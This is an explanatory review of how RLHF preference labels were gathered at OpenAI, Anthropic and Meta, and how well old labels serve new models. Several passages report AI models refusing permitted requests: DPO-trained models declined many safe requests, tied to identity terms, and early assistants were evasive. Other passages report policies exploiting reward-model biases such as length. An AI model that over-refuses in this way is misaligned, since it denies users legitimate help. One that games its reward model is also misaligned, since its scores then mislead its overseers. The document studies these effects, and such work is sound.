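Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether the answers are preferences at all. People often answer survey questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from the wording. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the resulting inconsistency was systematic and pushed the results in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

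The agreement rate can't show whether InstructGPT's labelers disagreed because they were guessing or because they had different preferences. Labelers would agree about 73% of the time if they all gave the same answer on 45% of pairs and guessed on the rest. They would also agree about 73% of the time if nobody guessed but, on every pair, 84% firmly preferred one output and 16% the other. Adding labelers might help to represent a minority view, but only in the second case. Asking the same person the same question weeks later would help to distinguish the two cases. OpenAI's screening tests measured how often candidates agreed with researchers, but not whether candidates gave the same answer twice.

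### Extension, evidence or authority

Whether 40 labelers are too few also depends on what their judgments are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. In the evidence role, they help the designers find out, for example, whether a statement is true or whether a community finds it offensive. In the authority role, they have a right to decide, because they represent the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their choices.

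| Role | Whom to hire | What to do when labelers and designers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who choose as the designers would | Follow the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Treat the labelers' view as a reason to reconsider |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Treat the labelers' view as a reason to reconsider |
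| Authority | A random or representative group | Follow the labelers, within limits |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they selected labelers partly for agreeing with them. On this view, the labelers didn't need to represent the public, because nobody hired them to do so. But one can then object that OpenAI's researchers, an even smaller group, don't represent the public either.

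Coyne also argues that the screening was inconsistent, because testing whether candidates could identify sensitive speech and asking which groups they knew about suggests that OpenAI wanted independent evidence. This criticism is only partly convincing. The sensitive-speech test compared candidates' flags with the researchers' own, which is necessary if labelers are to extend the designers' judgment. The self-assessment about groups fits Coyne's point better, since OpenAI was using it to find knowledge the researchers might lack. But Coyne allows that designers may themselves want to follow a community's standards, and labelers who know that community could then extend the designers' judgment.

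A stronger criticism is that labelers told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whose standard of harm to apply. Judging a joke about a religion, one labeler might ask what OpenAI would allow, another whether believers would be hurt, and a third might go by personal taste. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain low agreement rates. The guidelines did define all three words and give examples, but they advised labelers to judge borderline cases by what they themselves would like to receive.

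The idea of labelers as an authority fits InstructGPT worst, because OpenAI didn't choose them at random or promise to accept their decisions. Coyne warns that a company can appear to hand over responsibility to labelers while keeping control of the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by acknowledging that their own preferences shaped the data.

Using labelers to extend the customer's own judgment also suits the way vendors work. A customer can send written instructions, check a sample of labels against its own answers, and reject labelers who disagree too often. If the labelers' judgment were the authority, removing them for disagreeing would discard the judgments the customer wanted to collect.

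Coyne recommends separate procedures for judging different qualities. A company could decide on tone itself, use knowledgeable people to check medical facts, and ask a representative group when a model should take a political position. OpenAI's labelers answered separate questions about some of these qualities, but then combined them all in one ranking. A company could follow Coyne's proposal by collecting labels in separate batches, each with its own labelers and guidelines. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict.

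### A later set of guidelines

OpenAI had published its guidelines, so other organizations could adapt them. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) credits them as a partial source and links to the original document. It carries Nathan Lambert's name and the date 8 June 2023. The following month, Lambert co-presented a conference tutorial on RLHF as a representative of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets.

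Lambert's version is much simpler. Labelers compare two responses instead of four to nine and rate their preference from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). The scale has no midpoint, so labelers who see a tie must still choose 4 or 5. The only criterion is helpfulness, defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Two specific warnings replace the rule for weighing helpfulness against truth and harm: a response may promise to do a task without doing it, or may turn into an imaginary conversation between a person and an AI.

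These instructions were probably for the experiment in Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* (2023). Lambert co-wrote it, and Scale AI's labelers used the same eight-point scale to compare four open chatbots on 327 prompts. The match isn't certain, because Hugging Face reports asking labelers about truthfulness as well as helpfulness, while Lambert's instructions mention only helpfulness.

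In Coyne's terms, the adaptation changed the labelers' role. OpenAI had selected people who agreed with its researchers and given them rules for resolving conflicts. Lambert's labelers were to report their own preferences, so their answers look more like evidence of what users want than an extension of the designers' judgment. Combining the two sets of labels would therefore mix different standards, even though the records in both contain a prompt, some outputs and a choice.

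## Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta both collected human preference labels in weekly batches. Anthropic did this for about five weeks at the end of a project it published in April 2022. Meta collected 14 batches for Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot it released in July 2023.

### How Anthropic found its labelers

Anthropic started with Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website that pays people per task for small online jobs. Bai and colleagues invited US workers with the site's "Masters" qualification, because spot checks suggested that the wider workforce produced worse data. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the comparisons. The researchers read their conversations and kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated messages.

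Anthropic found other labelers through Upwork, which brought the regular group to about 30. Upwork workers earned an hourly wage, which made it easier to encourage careful conversations, but MTurk workers were faster and supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. When workers reported that a slower model made each task take longer, Anthropic raised the pay per task. A larger group of MTurk workers labeled less regularly and mostly tried to provoke harmful answers.

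Anthropic chose labelers by reading a few of their conversations, because Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, and this was easier than measuring the quality of their labels. OpenAI had chosen its InstructGPT labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers. Bai and colleagues measured agreement only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons, and found that labelers and researchers chose the same answer about 63% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% for OpenAI's summaries in 2020. They call this figure poor but suspect that the sample was unusually difficult, since their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

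### Why the guidelines were loose

Anthropic mostly let labelers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers wanted to test training methods rather than settle definitions. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They didn't test this by giving some labelers stricter guidelines.

Labelers got some instructions and examples. For example, if someone asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, "$317" is a terrible answer because the model can't look up prices. A good answer would state this limit and estimate a few hundred dollars. Labelers were also told that "lying isn't helpful" and, in the longer instructions, to check specific claims. They still often preferred answers with broken web addresses, which they could have caught by clicking on them.

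Benchmark tasks didn't suit this project because each labeler held a different conversation, so there was no common set of questions with trusted answers. Bai and colleagues tried having labelers rate each other's conversations, but people who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the answers they had to choose between were harder to tell apart. Frequent model updates kept the labels current but made it harder to tell who was labeling well, since scores from different weeks were hard to compare.

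### Choosing the more harmful answer

Anthropic collected two kinds of comparisons. For helpfulness, labelers asked the model for help with any text task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the *more harmful* reply, and the conversation continued from it. In training, Anthropic then treated the other reply as the better one.

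Suppose a labeler asks for help robbing a bank and sees a short refusal and a partial plan. The labeler picks the plan as the more harmful reply, so the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. But because the conversation continues from the harmful replies, the data contain few examples of a really good response to someone who keeps asking, such as one that explains the danger and tries to change the person's mind. As a result, the reward model gives a high score even to "I can't answer that."

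As a result, some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* also attributes the assistant's evasiveness to the labeling, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They planned to have labelers choose the best reply in future, although in an early version some labelers had found it confusing to provoke bad behavior while rewarding good behavior.

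### Did labels from updated models help?

Anthropic's dataset has three parts, depending on which models wrote the answers. The first model had learned to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a good assistant. Next came best-of-N answers, usually the highest-scoring of 16, and finally answers from policies trained with RLHF:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
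|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Weekly RLHF policies | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The weekly updates were meant to add more very good answers to the data. The reward model was less reliable for these answers because it had been trained on few of them, and a trained policy produces mostly answers with high scores. Each week, labelers chatted with the newest policies, and their comparisons went into the training data for the next ones.

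RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would make the next batch less varied too. Anthropic therefore gave labelers several versions of the policy at once, including some from earlier rounds. The labelers' choices also showed which versions they preferred.

Labelers clearly preferred the policies trained with weekly data to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and the same total amount of data. One used the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three parts of the dataset. Labelers preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

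This is good evidence that labels on better answers are more useful than the same number of labels on the first model's answers. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates, because another third of the mixture was best-of-N data, which doesn't require training a new policy every week. Comparing equal amounts of best-of-N data and weekly data would have separated their effects. The labelers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the labelers probably improved, which may also have made the later labels better.

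### Meta's 1.4 million comparisons

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic. Meta's first weekly batch had 5,561 and its last had 249,356. More than half of the total arrived in the last four weeks, as Meta added labelers and the existing ones got faster.

According to *Llama 2*, Meta first bought written answers from vendors for the model to imitate. The researchers then compared 180 of these with the model's own answers and found that the model's were often just as good. They stopped at 27,540 written answers and had labelers spend more of their time comparing answers.

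OpenAI had saved reading time by having labelers rank up to nine answers to one prompt. Meta's labelers compared only two answers at a time because Meta wanted as many different prompts as possible. Most comparisons were part of longer conversations, with an average of 3.9 turns. Prompts started fairly simple and became harder from batch to batch.

Meta selected its labelers more formally than Anthropic did. Candidates took four tests, which covered grammar and writing, sensitive topics, judging answers, and writing answers to prompts. In the third test, they had to match the researchers' preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Meta says the tests selected people for its "different data collection tasks" but not who took which, so some may have been only for people who wrote answers.

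The researchers also found that models trained on written answers from different vendors performed very differently, so the vendors' data still needed checking.

### How Meta used the four grades

Anthropic had recorded how strong each preference was, but only used this to discard the weakest ones. Meta built its labelers' four grades into the reward model's training by adding a margin, m, to the loss:

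loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31 for a "negligibly better/unsure" label and 2.13 for a "significantly better" label. Training therefore pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart.

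Compared with no margin, the larger margin raised accuracy slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average. But it made the model slightly worse on pairs that labelers could barely tell apart.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under separate guidelines and trained a reward model for each. Like Anthropic's labelers, Meta's safety labelers tried to provoke unsafe answers, but they then chose the safer answer instead of the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues had recommended that other developers collect harmlessness data this way.

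The safer of two answers could still be unsafe, so labelers also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. In 47%, both were safe, and in the remaining 18%, only the preferred answer was safe. Meta left out any comparison in which the labeler had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Training the safety model to classify answers as safe or unsafe, as well as to rank them, raised the share of unsafe answers it identified from 73% to 90%.

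During reinforcement learning, Meta gave the policy the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta could change the model's priorities by changing this rule and keeping its existing labels, whereas OpenAI would have needed new labels to change InstructGPT's priorities.

### Reward model accuracy as the batches grew

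Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. Accuracy rose as the researchers trained on more weeks of data, and larger reward models did better than smaller ones. The improvement had not leveled off by the last batch, so the researchers expected more labels to help.

The final reward models still agreed with labelers less often than one might expect after 1.4 million comparisons:

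| Labeler's grade | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Each column shows that model's accuracy on its own kind of comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's labels, scored 58.6% on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety.

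The averages are low partly because many comparisons were close. As Llama 2-Chat improved, the two answers were more often equally good, and the share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels rose sharply from batch to batch. Accuracy also fell across the three parts of Anthropic's dataset, probably for the same reason. A reward model's accuracy on new batches can therefore fall even as the model improves, and a team that looks only at this figure may wrongly conclude that its latest labels are bad.

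Meta collected new labels before each round of tuning because of distribution shift. It didn't publish a test of how much the new labels mattered, such as training a later version with an old reward model, so Anthropic's controlled comparison is more direct evidence that fresh labels help.

### What a weekly schedule requires

Labelers at both companies chatted with live models, so they needed a working model every week. A failed training run could leave them with last week's version or none at all. Training also had to fit within the week. Reinforcement learning for the largest Llama 2-Chat model took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours, which left most of a week for training the reward model, testing the policy and fixing mistakes.

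To save time and money, Meta used its latest reward models to choose among candidate policies and had people evaluate only the major versions. This risks selecting policies that exploit the reward models' mistakes. Meta therefore also scored the candidates with a second reward model, trained on public datasets, and saw no sign that the scores were diverging from human preferences.

The workflow also needs enough prompts. Labelers at both companies wrote their own for the comparisons, but reinforcement learning used far more than they wrote. Anthropic took 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and had a language model write another 369,000, showing the model about ten good examples at a time.

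Larger batches need more labelers. If each comparison in Meta's last batch took two minutes (an assumption, since Meta didn't publish the time), the batch would have needed about 8,300 hours of work, or more than 200 people working full-time for a week. During its weekly phase, Anthropic averaged only about 4,400 usable comparisons a week, which a few dozen people could manage.

Finally, the companies had to decide what the next batch should test. Meta included answers from both the old and the new version of its chatbot, so the labels showed whether the new one had become worse at anything. Version 3, which was trained only on answers from version 2, became worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta also trained later versions on the best answers from earlier ones. Anthropic suggested topics to its labelers over Slack. One suggestion was to ask why it is important to include machine screws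 when cooking pasta, to see whether the model would object.

### A six-week data contract

Companies that buy labels from a vendor have to plan much of this before the first batch. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* in the RLHF textbook describes the typical six-week contract. The customer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The customer must also have its training software, tests and plans for using the labels ready, because the vendor needs feedback on early batches to improve later ones.

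The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the customer will probably throw away a larger share of these labels than of later ones. By week four or five, the labels should be visibly improving the model. The batches get larger over time, so most of the money goes to labels collected after the early problems have been found. Meta's batches grew in a similar way, and the first three contained less than 4% of all its comparisons.

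A team doing this for the first time may reach the last weeks without any improvement. It may then have to keep collecting labels on answers from a model it doesn't trust, because vendors schedule labelers well ahead and can't easily postpone the work. Lambert warns that labels can become outdated if a team can't use them promptly, and thinks companies have probably wasted millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

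Vendors have a limited supply of good labelers and favor large or famous customers. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

Lambert's example is a small contract of about $500,000. The post *llama 2 from meta* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimates that Meta's comparisons would have cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 each. At that price, $500,000 would buy about 28,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than Meta's third batch. This is an outsider's estimate, and Meta may have paid less for such a large order.

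### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Companies have published much less about this work since *Llama 2*. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of language models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each family, such as how the company chose its labelers and how many comparisons it collected, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete).

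Only early GPT, Claude and Llama models had good documentation, mostly from the InstructGPT paper, Bai and colleagues, and *Llama 2*. Later reports focused on test results and new abilities. In their 2025 reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't explain whether or how they used human comparisons in training. Anthropic did say that outside companies managed the people who chose preferred answers for its models. In its Llama 4 document, Meta mentioned a mixture of vendor data and AI-generated data for safety, but gave no amounts.

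The survey contains at least one mistake. It says Bai and colleagues don't explicitly state how many comparisons they collected, but their paper gives the number for each part of the dataset. The mistake concerns an early, well-documented project, so it doesn't weaken the finding that disclosure declined.

Chalkidis doesn't rule out commercial secrecy as a reason companies leave this information out, but thinks other causes matter more. Companies have turned to reasoning and other new abilities, may have little new to report about human comparisons, and increasingly train on judgments made by AI models. The survey can't show how much each cause contributed, because it relies on the same documents that omit the information. A report that doesn't mention labelers is also weak evidence that a company stopped using them.

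Chalkidis also objects that the companies' silence hides the labelers' work. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource labeling around the world, mostly to poorer countries, but the companies don't acknowledge this in their documents. Without knowing who the labelers are and what they are told to do, outsiders can't judge their working conditions or tell whose preferences a model was trained on.

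Lambert writes that by 2026 there was still no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. Contracts may be part of the reason, since a vendor's default terms often forbid customers from releasing what they make with the data. A company that wanted to publish its comparisons would have to negotiate that right before the first batch arrived.

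## Released preference datasets and how well old labels serve new models

Anthropic and OpenAI published many of their human preference comparisons, so other teams could train on them without hiring labelers. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues count more than 200 models trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Reuse fits the way most researchers work, since *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most RLHF as offline, with labels collected only once.

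### Who used the labels

Meta trained its first reward models for Llama 2-Chat on public datasets while its own labelers were still getting started. *Llama 2* lists 166,353 comparisons from Anthropic and 176,625 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI. Including several other sources, the public data totaled about 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta's own 1.4 million. Most of the public data came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, not from hired labelers.

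Meta kept using older public labels after collecting its own. It trained its final safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons as well as its own. Meta's researchers saw no sign that the public data made their reward models worse, and hoped it would make them harder for the policy to exploit. Chalkidis found no information about whether Meta did the same with later Llama models.

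Academic teams relied on the same datasets. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) fitted reward models to Anthropic's comparisons, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Back to Basics* (2024) trained the language models Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's labels, and also trained Pythia on 93,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons. That is more than the 64,709 that OpenAI used for its final reward models, presumably because the release included comparisons collected for other purposes. NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset is another source of training data for reward models, according to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024).

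Anthropic collected its preference data to make an assistant helpful and harmless, but many later users had other aims. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing Anthropic's work and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to test training algorithms or cited the work as background.

### Reusing labels through a reward model

A team that has the original comparisons can train a new reward model on them. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) did this with Anthropic's data and three other public datasets, using models from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The labels stay the same, but the new reward model can start from a more capable language model.

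A team can also train several policies against a finished reward model without needing the comparisons behind it, as OpenAI did with its three sizes of InstructGPT. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model. The policy's answers grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The researchers corrected for length when they chose which version of the policy to keep, but the bias remained in the reward model.

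### Training a policy directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses the fact that the ordinary KL-penalized training has a known best solution. If π is the policy that maximizes the penalized reward and ρ is the starting model, then:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + c(x)

The reward of an answer therefore depends on how much more likely the policy makes it than the starting model did. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Putting the rest into the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

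loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x) ) )

Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the loss is about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. The policy doesn't generate answers during training, so old comparisons are enough to train it.

Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to find out what models learn from Anthropic's labels. They picked three older models without extensive safety training, so that they could attribute new safety behavior to the dataset. After training on the full dataset, the models refused many unsafe requests, but also many safe ones:

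| Model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 61% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 63% | 26% |

Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused less than 2% of either kind. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the figures include some answers where the model merely failed to understand the question.

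The refusals also depended on whom a request mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests containing "African American" but only 20% of those containing "older". Some identity terms, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the harmlessness data, where labelers tried to provoke bad answers, than in the helpfulness data. The researchers removed every comparison whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. GPT-2's refusals then fell from 34% to 23% for safe requests, but also from 61% to 49% for unsafe ones. Pythia's refusals of safe requests didn't fall, so the identity terms can't be the only cause.

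### Why labels age

Old preference labels still hold when a better model appears, but they become less useful because they compare few of the responses the new model is likely to produce.

Suppose an old preference dataset contains two answers to a user who asks how to remove red wine from a wool sweater. Answer A recommends bleach, which damages wool, and answer B says only "Wash it." The labeler prefers B. A newer model would write neither answer. It would explain how to blot the stain, use cool water and test a cleaner on a hidden spot, and its main remaining mistake would be sometimes recommending hot water, which can shrink wool. Training a reward model on the old pair teaches it to prefer vague advice to harmful advice, but teaches it nothing about water temperature. Training the new model on the pair with DPO adjusts the relative probability of two answers it would almost never give,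 and could even make it favor short, vague ones.

Much of Anthropic's harmlessness data has a similar weakness. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the preferred answers, a tenth of the total, and judged only 11.8% acceptable. In 44.5%, the model avoided harm by failing at the task, for example by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The other 43.7% were harmful, and labelers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. The researchers classified the answers themselves and checked each one once, so other readers might classify them differently. But a model that already refuses politely and explains why would learn little from most of these pairs.

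Labels also become outdated when a company changes its labeling guidelines, as OpenAI did between training and evaluating InstructGPT. A team that reuses someone else's data adopts the priorities its labelers followed.

Meta's tests of outside reward models show the combined effect of newer answers, different guidelines and different labelers on how well a model matches human labels. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project agreed with Anthropic's labelers on 68% of helpfulness comparisons and with OpenAI's on 72% of summary comparisons. On Meta's comparisons of Llama 2-Chat answers, it agreed on only 54% for helpfulness and 53% for safety, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Meta's comparisons were harder, since Meta's own helpfulness model reached only 63% on them, but that was still much better than the outside model. The tests can't separate the three effects because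 all three factors changed at once.

### Asking new people about old answers

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpful part and half from the harmless part. Two students judged each item and could choose either answer or neither. The instructions were deliberately general and didn't define quality.

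The two students gave the same response 59% of the time. Random responses with the same frequency of each option would have matched about 36% of the time. The 59% isn't comparable with the 73% at OpenAI, where labelers chose between two outputs or researchers left ties out. If a "neither" from one student also counts as agreement, the rate rises to 81%. In the other 19% of cases, the students preferred opposite answers.

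The students also rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the preference implied by each student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved "neither", but the students still labeled the same answers noticeably differently when the question changed. Only about a quarter of the items with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other.

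Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the students' judgments with each other, not with those of Anthropic's original labelers, so the results don't measure how far standards have moved since 2022. They do mean that a team can't assume its own labelers would have made the choices stored in an old dataset, even if both groups were careful.

### New answers, old labels

Several experiments compare "online" and "offline" training on preference data, but in most of them "online" means that the policy writes new answers during training, not that people provide new labels. In the offline version, the policy trains directly on stored pairs. In the online version, a reward model trained on the same labels evaluates the policy's new answers. Both versions therefore rely on offline collection by the definitions used for OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects, and comparing them tests how best to use old labels.

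Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran this test at Google DeepMind. They used OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the human labels, then replaced all the labels with that model's choices. They later used the same model to judge the finished policies on 2,048 prompts. Using it in place of human labelers throughout let them measure quality cheaply and consistently.

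The researchers trained the offline policies on the relabeled pairs with IPO, a method related to DPO that uses a squared-error loss. For the online policies, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs. The policy then wrote new pairs of answers, the preference model chose between them, and the policy trained on those choices with the same loss.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones did, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The result is more convincing because the researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version. However, they didn't equalize computation, and online training needs more of it.

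Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and trained another policy on them offline. It saw the same answers as the online policy but usually did little better than ordinary offline training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers didn't have to come from exactly the latest policy.
- They trained offline on pairs written by the best online policies. The results were only slightly better than the starting model, even though the answers were much better. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better.
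- They increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters while keeping the same preference model. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly.

The experiment with better answers is the most relevant to reuse, because it suggests that a team can't fix offline training just by finding a dataset with excellent answers. The answers also need to resemble what the team's own model writes. They can differ too much whether they come from an old dataset built with weaker models or a new one built with much stronger models.

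Offline training also made the policies better at telling which stored answer was preferred but, unexpectedly, less likely to produce the preferred answers. It lowered the probability of the rejected answers even more, which reduces the loss without teaching the policies to write the preferred ones.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to the 2026 ICLR conference, provides evidence with the original human labels. For *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, researchers trained Pythia models on OpenAI's summary comparisons and had GPT-4o compare the results with human-written summaries:

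| Training | Wins, 1.4 billion parameters | Wins, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the stored pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on new answers ranked by a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |

Both kinds of DPO used the same labels, starting model, loss and number of training steps. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and training used the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked ones as the pair. Even offline DPO raised the larger model's win rate by 24 points, so the old labels were still very useful. But these Pythia models were smaller than some of the models whose summaries OpenAI's labelers had judged, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new model writes better answers than the labeled ones.

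### Why a reward model helps

The advantage of online training is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the labels it learned from. The ICLR submission includes a proof that the two methods should give equally good policies under ideal conditions, where training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and policy can represent the same preferences.

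The researchers favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under that rule. DPO has to search for a good policy directly among far more possibilities, so it needs more data. This explanation fits the results better than the others they tested, but they don't claim to have ruled those out.

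Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, studied mathematically when training on stored pairs is guaranteed to work. Their guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the stored answers represent those a good policy would give. In simplified form, they assume a number C such that:

average squared error on good answers ≤ C × average squared error on stored answers

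The error is the difference between the scores implied by the trained policy and by the ideal one. If C is 100, an average squared error of 0.01 on the stored answers could mean an error of 1 on the good ones. More labels for the stored answers can reduce the error on those answers, but C stays large if the dataset contains few answers like the good ones. If it contains none, as in the wine stain example, there may be no finite C and so no guarantee.

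The theory guarantees only worst-case performance, so a policy can do better. The choice of loss also matters. In a small summarization experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO's squared loss worked better than DPO's loss, as their analysis had predicted.

### How often new answers are needed

Lanchantin and colleagues tested schedules between the two extremes. They varied how many training updates passed before the latest policy supplied new answers. A public reward model labeled answers to ordinary user requests, and a program checked answers to math problems. No people labeled anything. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests:

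| New answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Accuracy on Math500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO training | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| Only once, from the starting model | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 updates | Not reported (unstable) | 58.9% |
| Every 10 updates | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| After every update | 62.8% | 58.7% |

Refreshing the answers every 10 updates worked almost as well as refreshing them at every update. The offline policy did much worse on general requests, even though it learned from its own starting model's answers, so its labels matched it much better than labels from another company's dataset would.

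This supports labeling in batches in principle, but the intervals between refreshes were short. Training on general requests took 1,500 updates, so refreshing every 10 updates means about 150 rounds, compared with Meta's 14 batches. The experiment doesn't show that weekly labeling captures most of the benefit.

### Can fresh batches make up for old labels?

A company can pool old preference labels with new ones, as OpenAI did when it trained models to summarize Reddit posts.

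*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared three ways of using preference data over four rounds: only the newest batch, a fixed-size mixture of old and new batches, and all batches together. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between pairs of answers in place of people, and the researchers fitted a much smaller reward model to the choices.

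All three approaches, which used only the newest batch, a mixture of batches, or every batch, did much better in the fourth round than the single batch had in the first. Even the newest batch alone did better, so fresh labels helped without more data. The mixture did slightly better than the newest batch alone, and using every batch did best. Old labels were worth keeping, though much of their value came from having more data. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

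The new batches worked best when each policy restarted from the original model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. Asghari and colleagues found that a batched version that also pooled all the choices and restarted the policy each time was better than offline training. They extrapolated that a million choices collected with their best online method would match a billion collected offline, but their experiments included only up to about 200,000 choices.

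So the reply is largely right about distribution shift. It is much less well tested for changes in guidelines or labelers, because most of these experiments used a judge whose standards never changed:

| Experiment | Source of the preferences | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* | People, then a reward model trained on their choices | GPT-4o |
| Tang and colleagues | A model trained on human labels | The same model |
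| Lanchantin and colleagues, general requests | A public reward model | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Wolf and colleagues | A large reward model | The same reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | A large reward model trained on human feedback | The same reward model |

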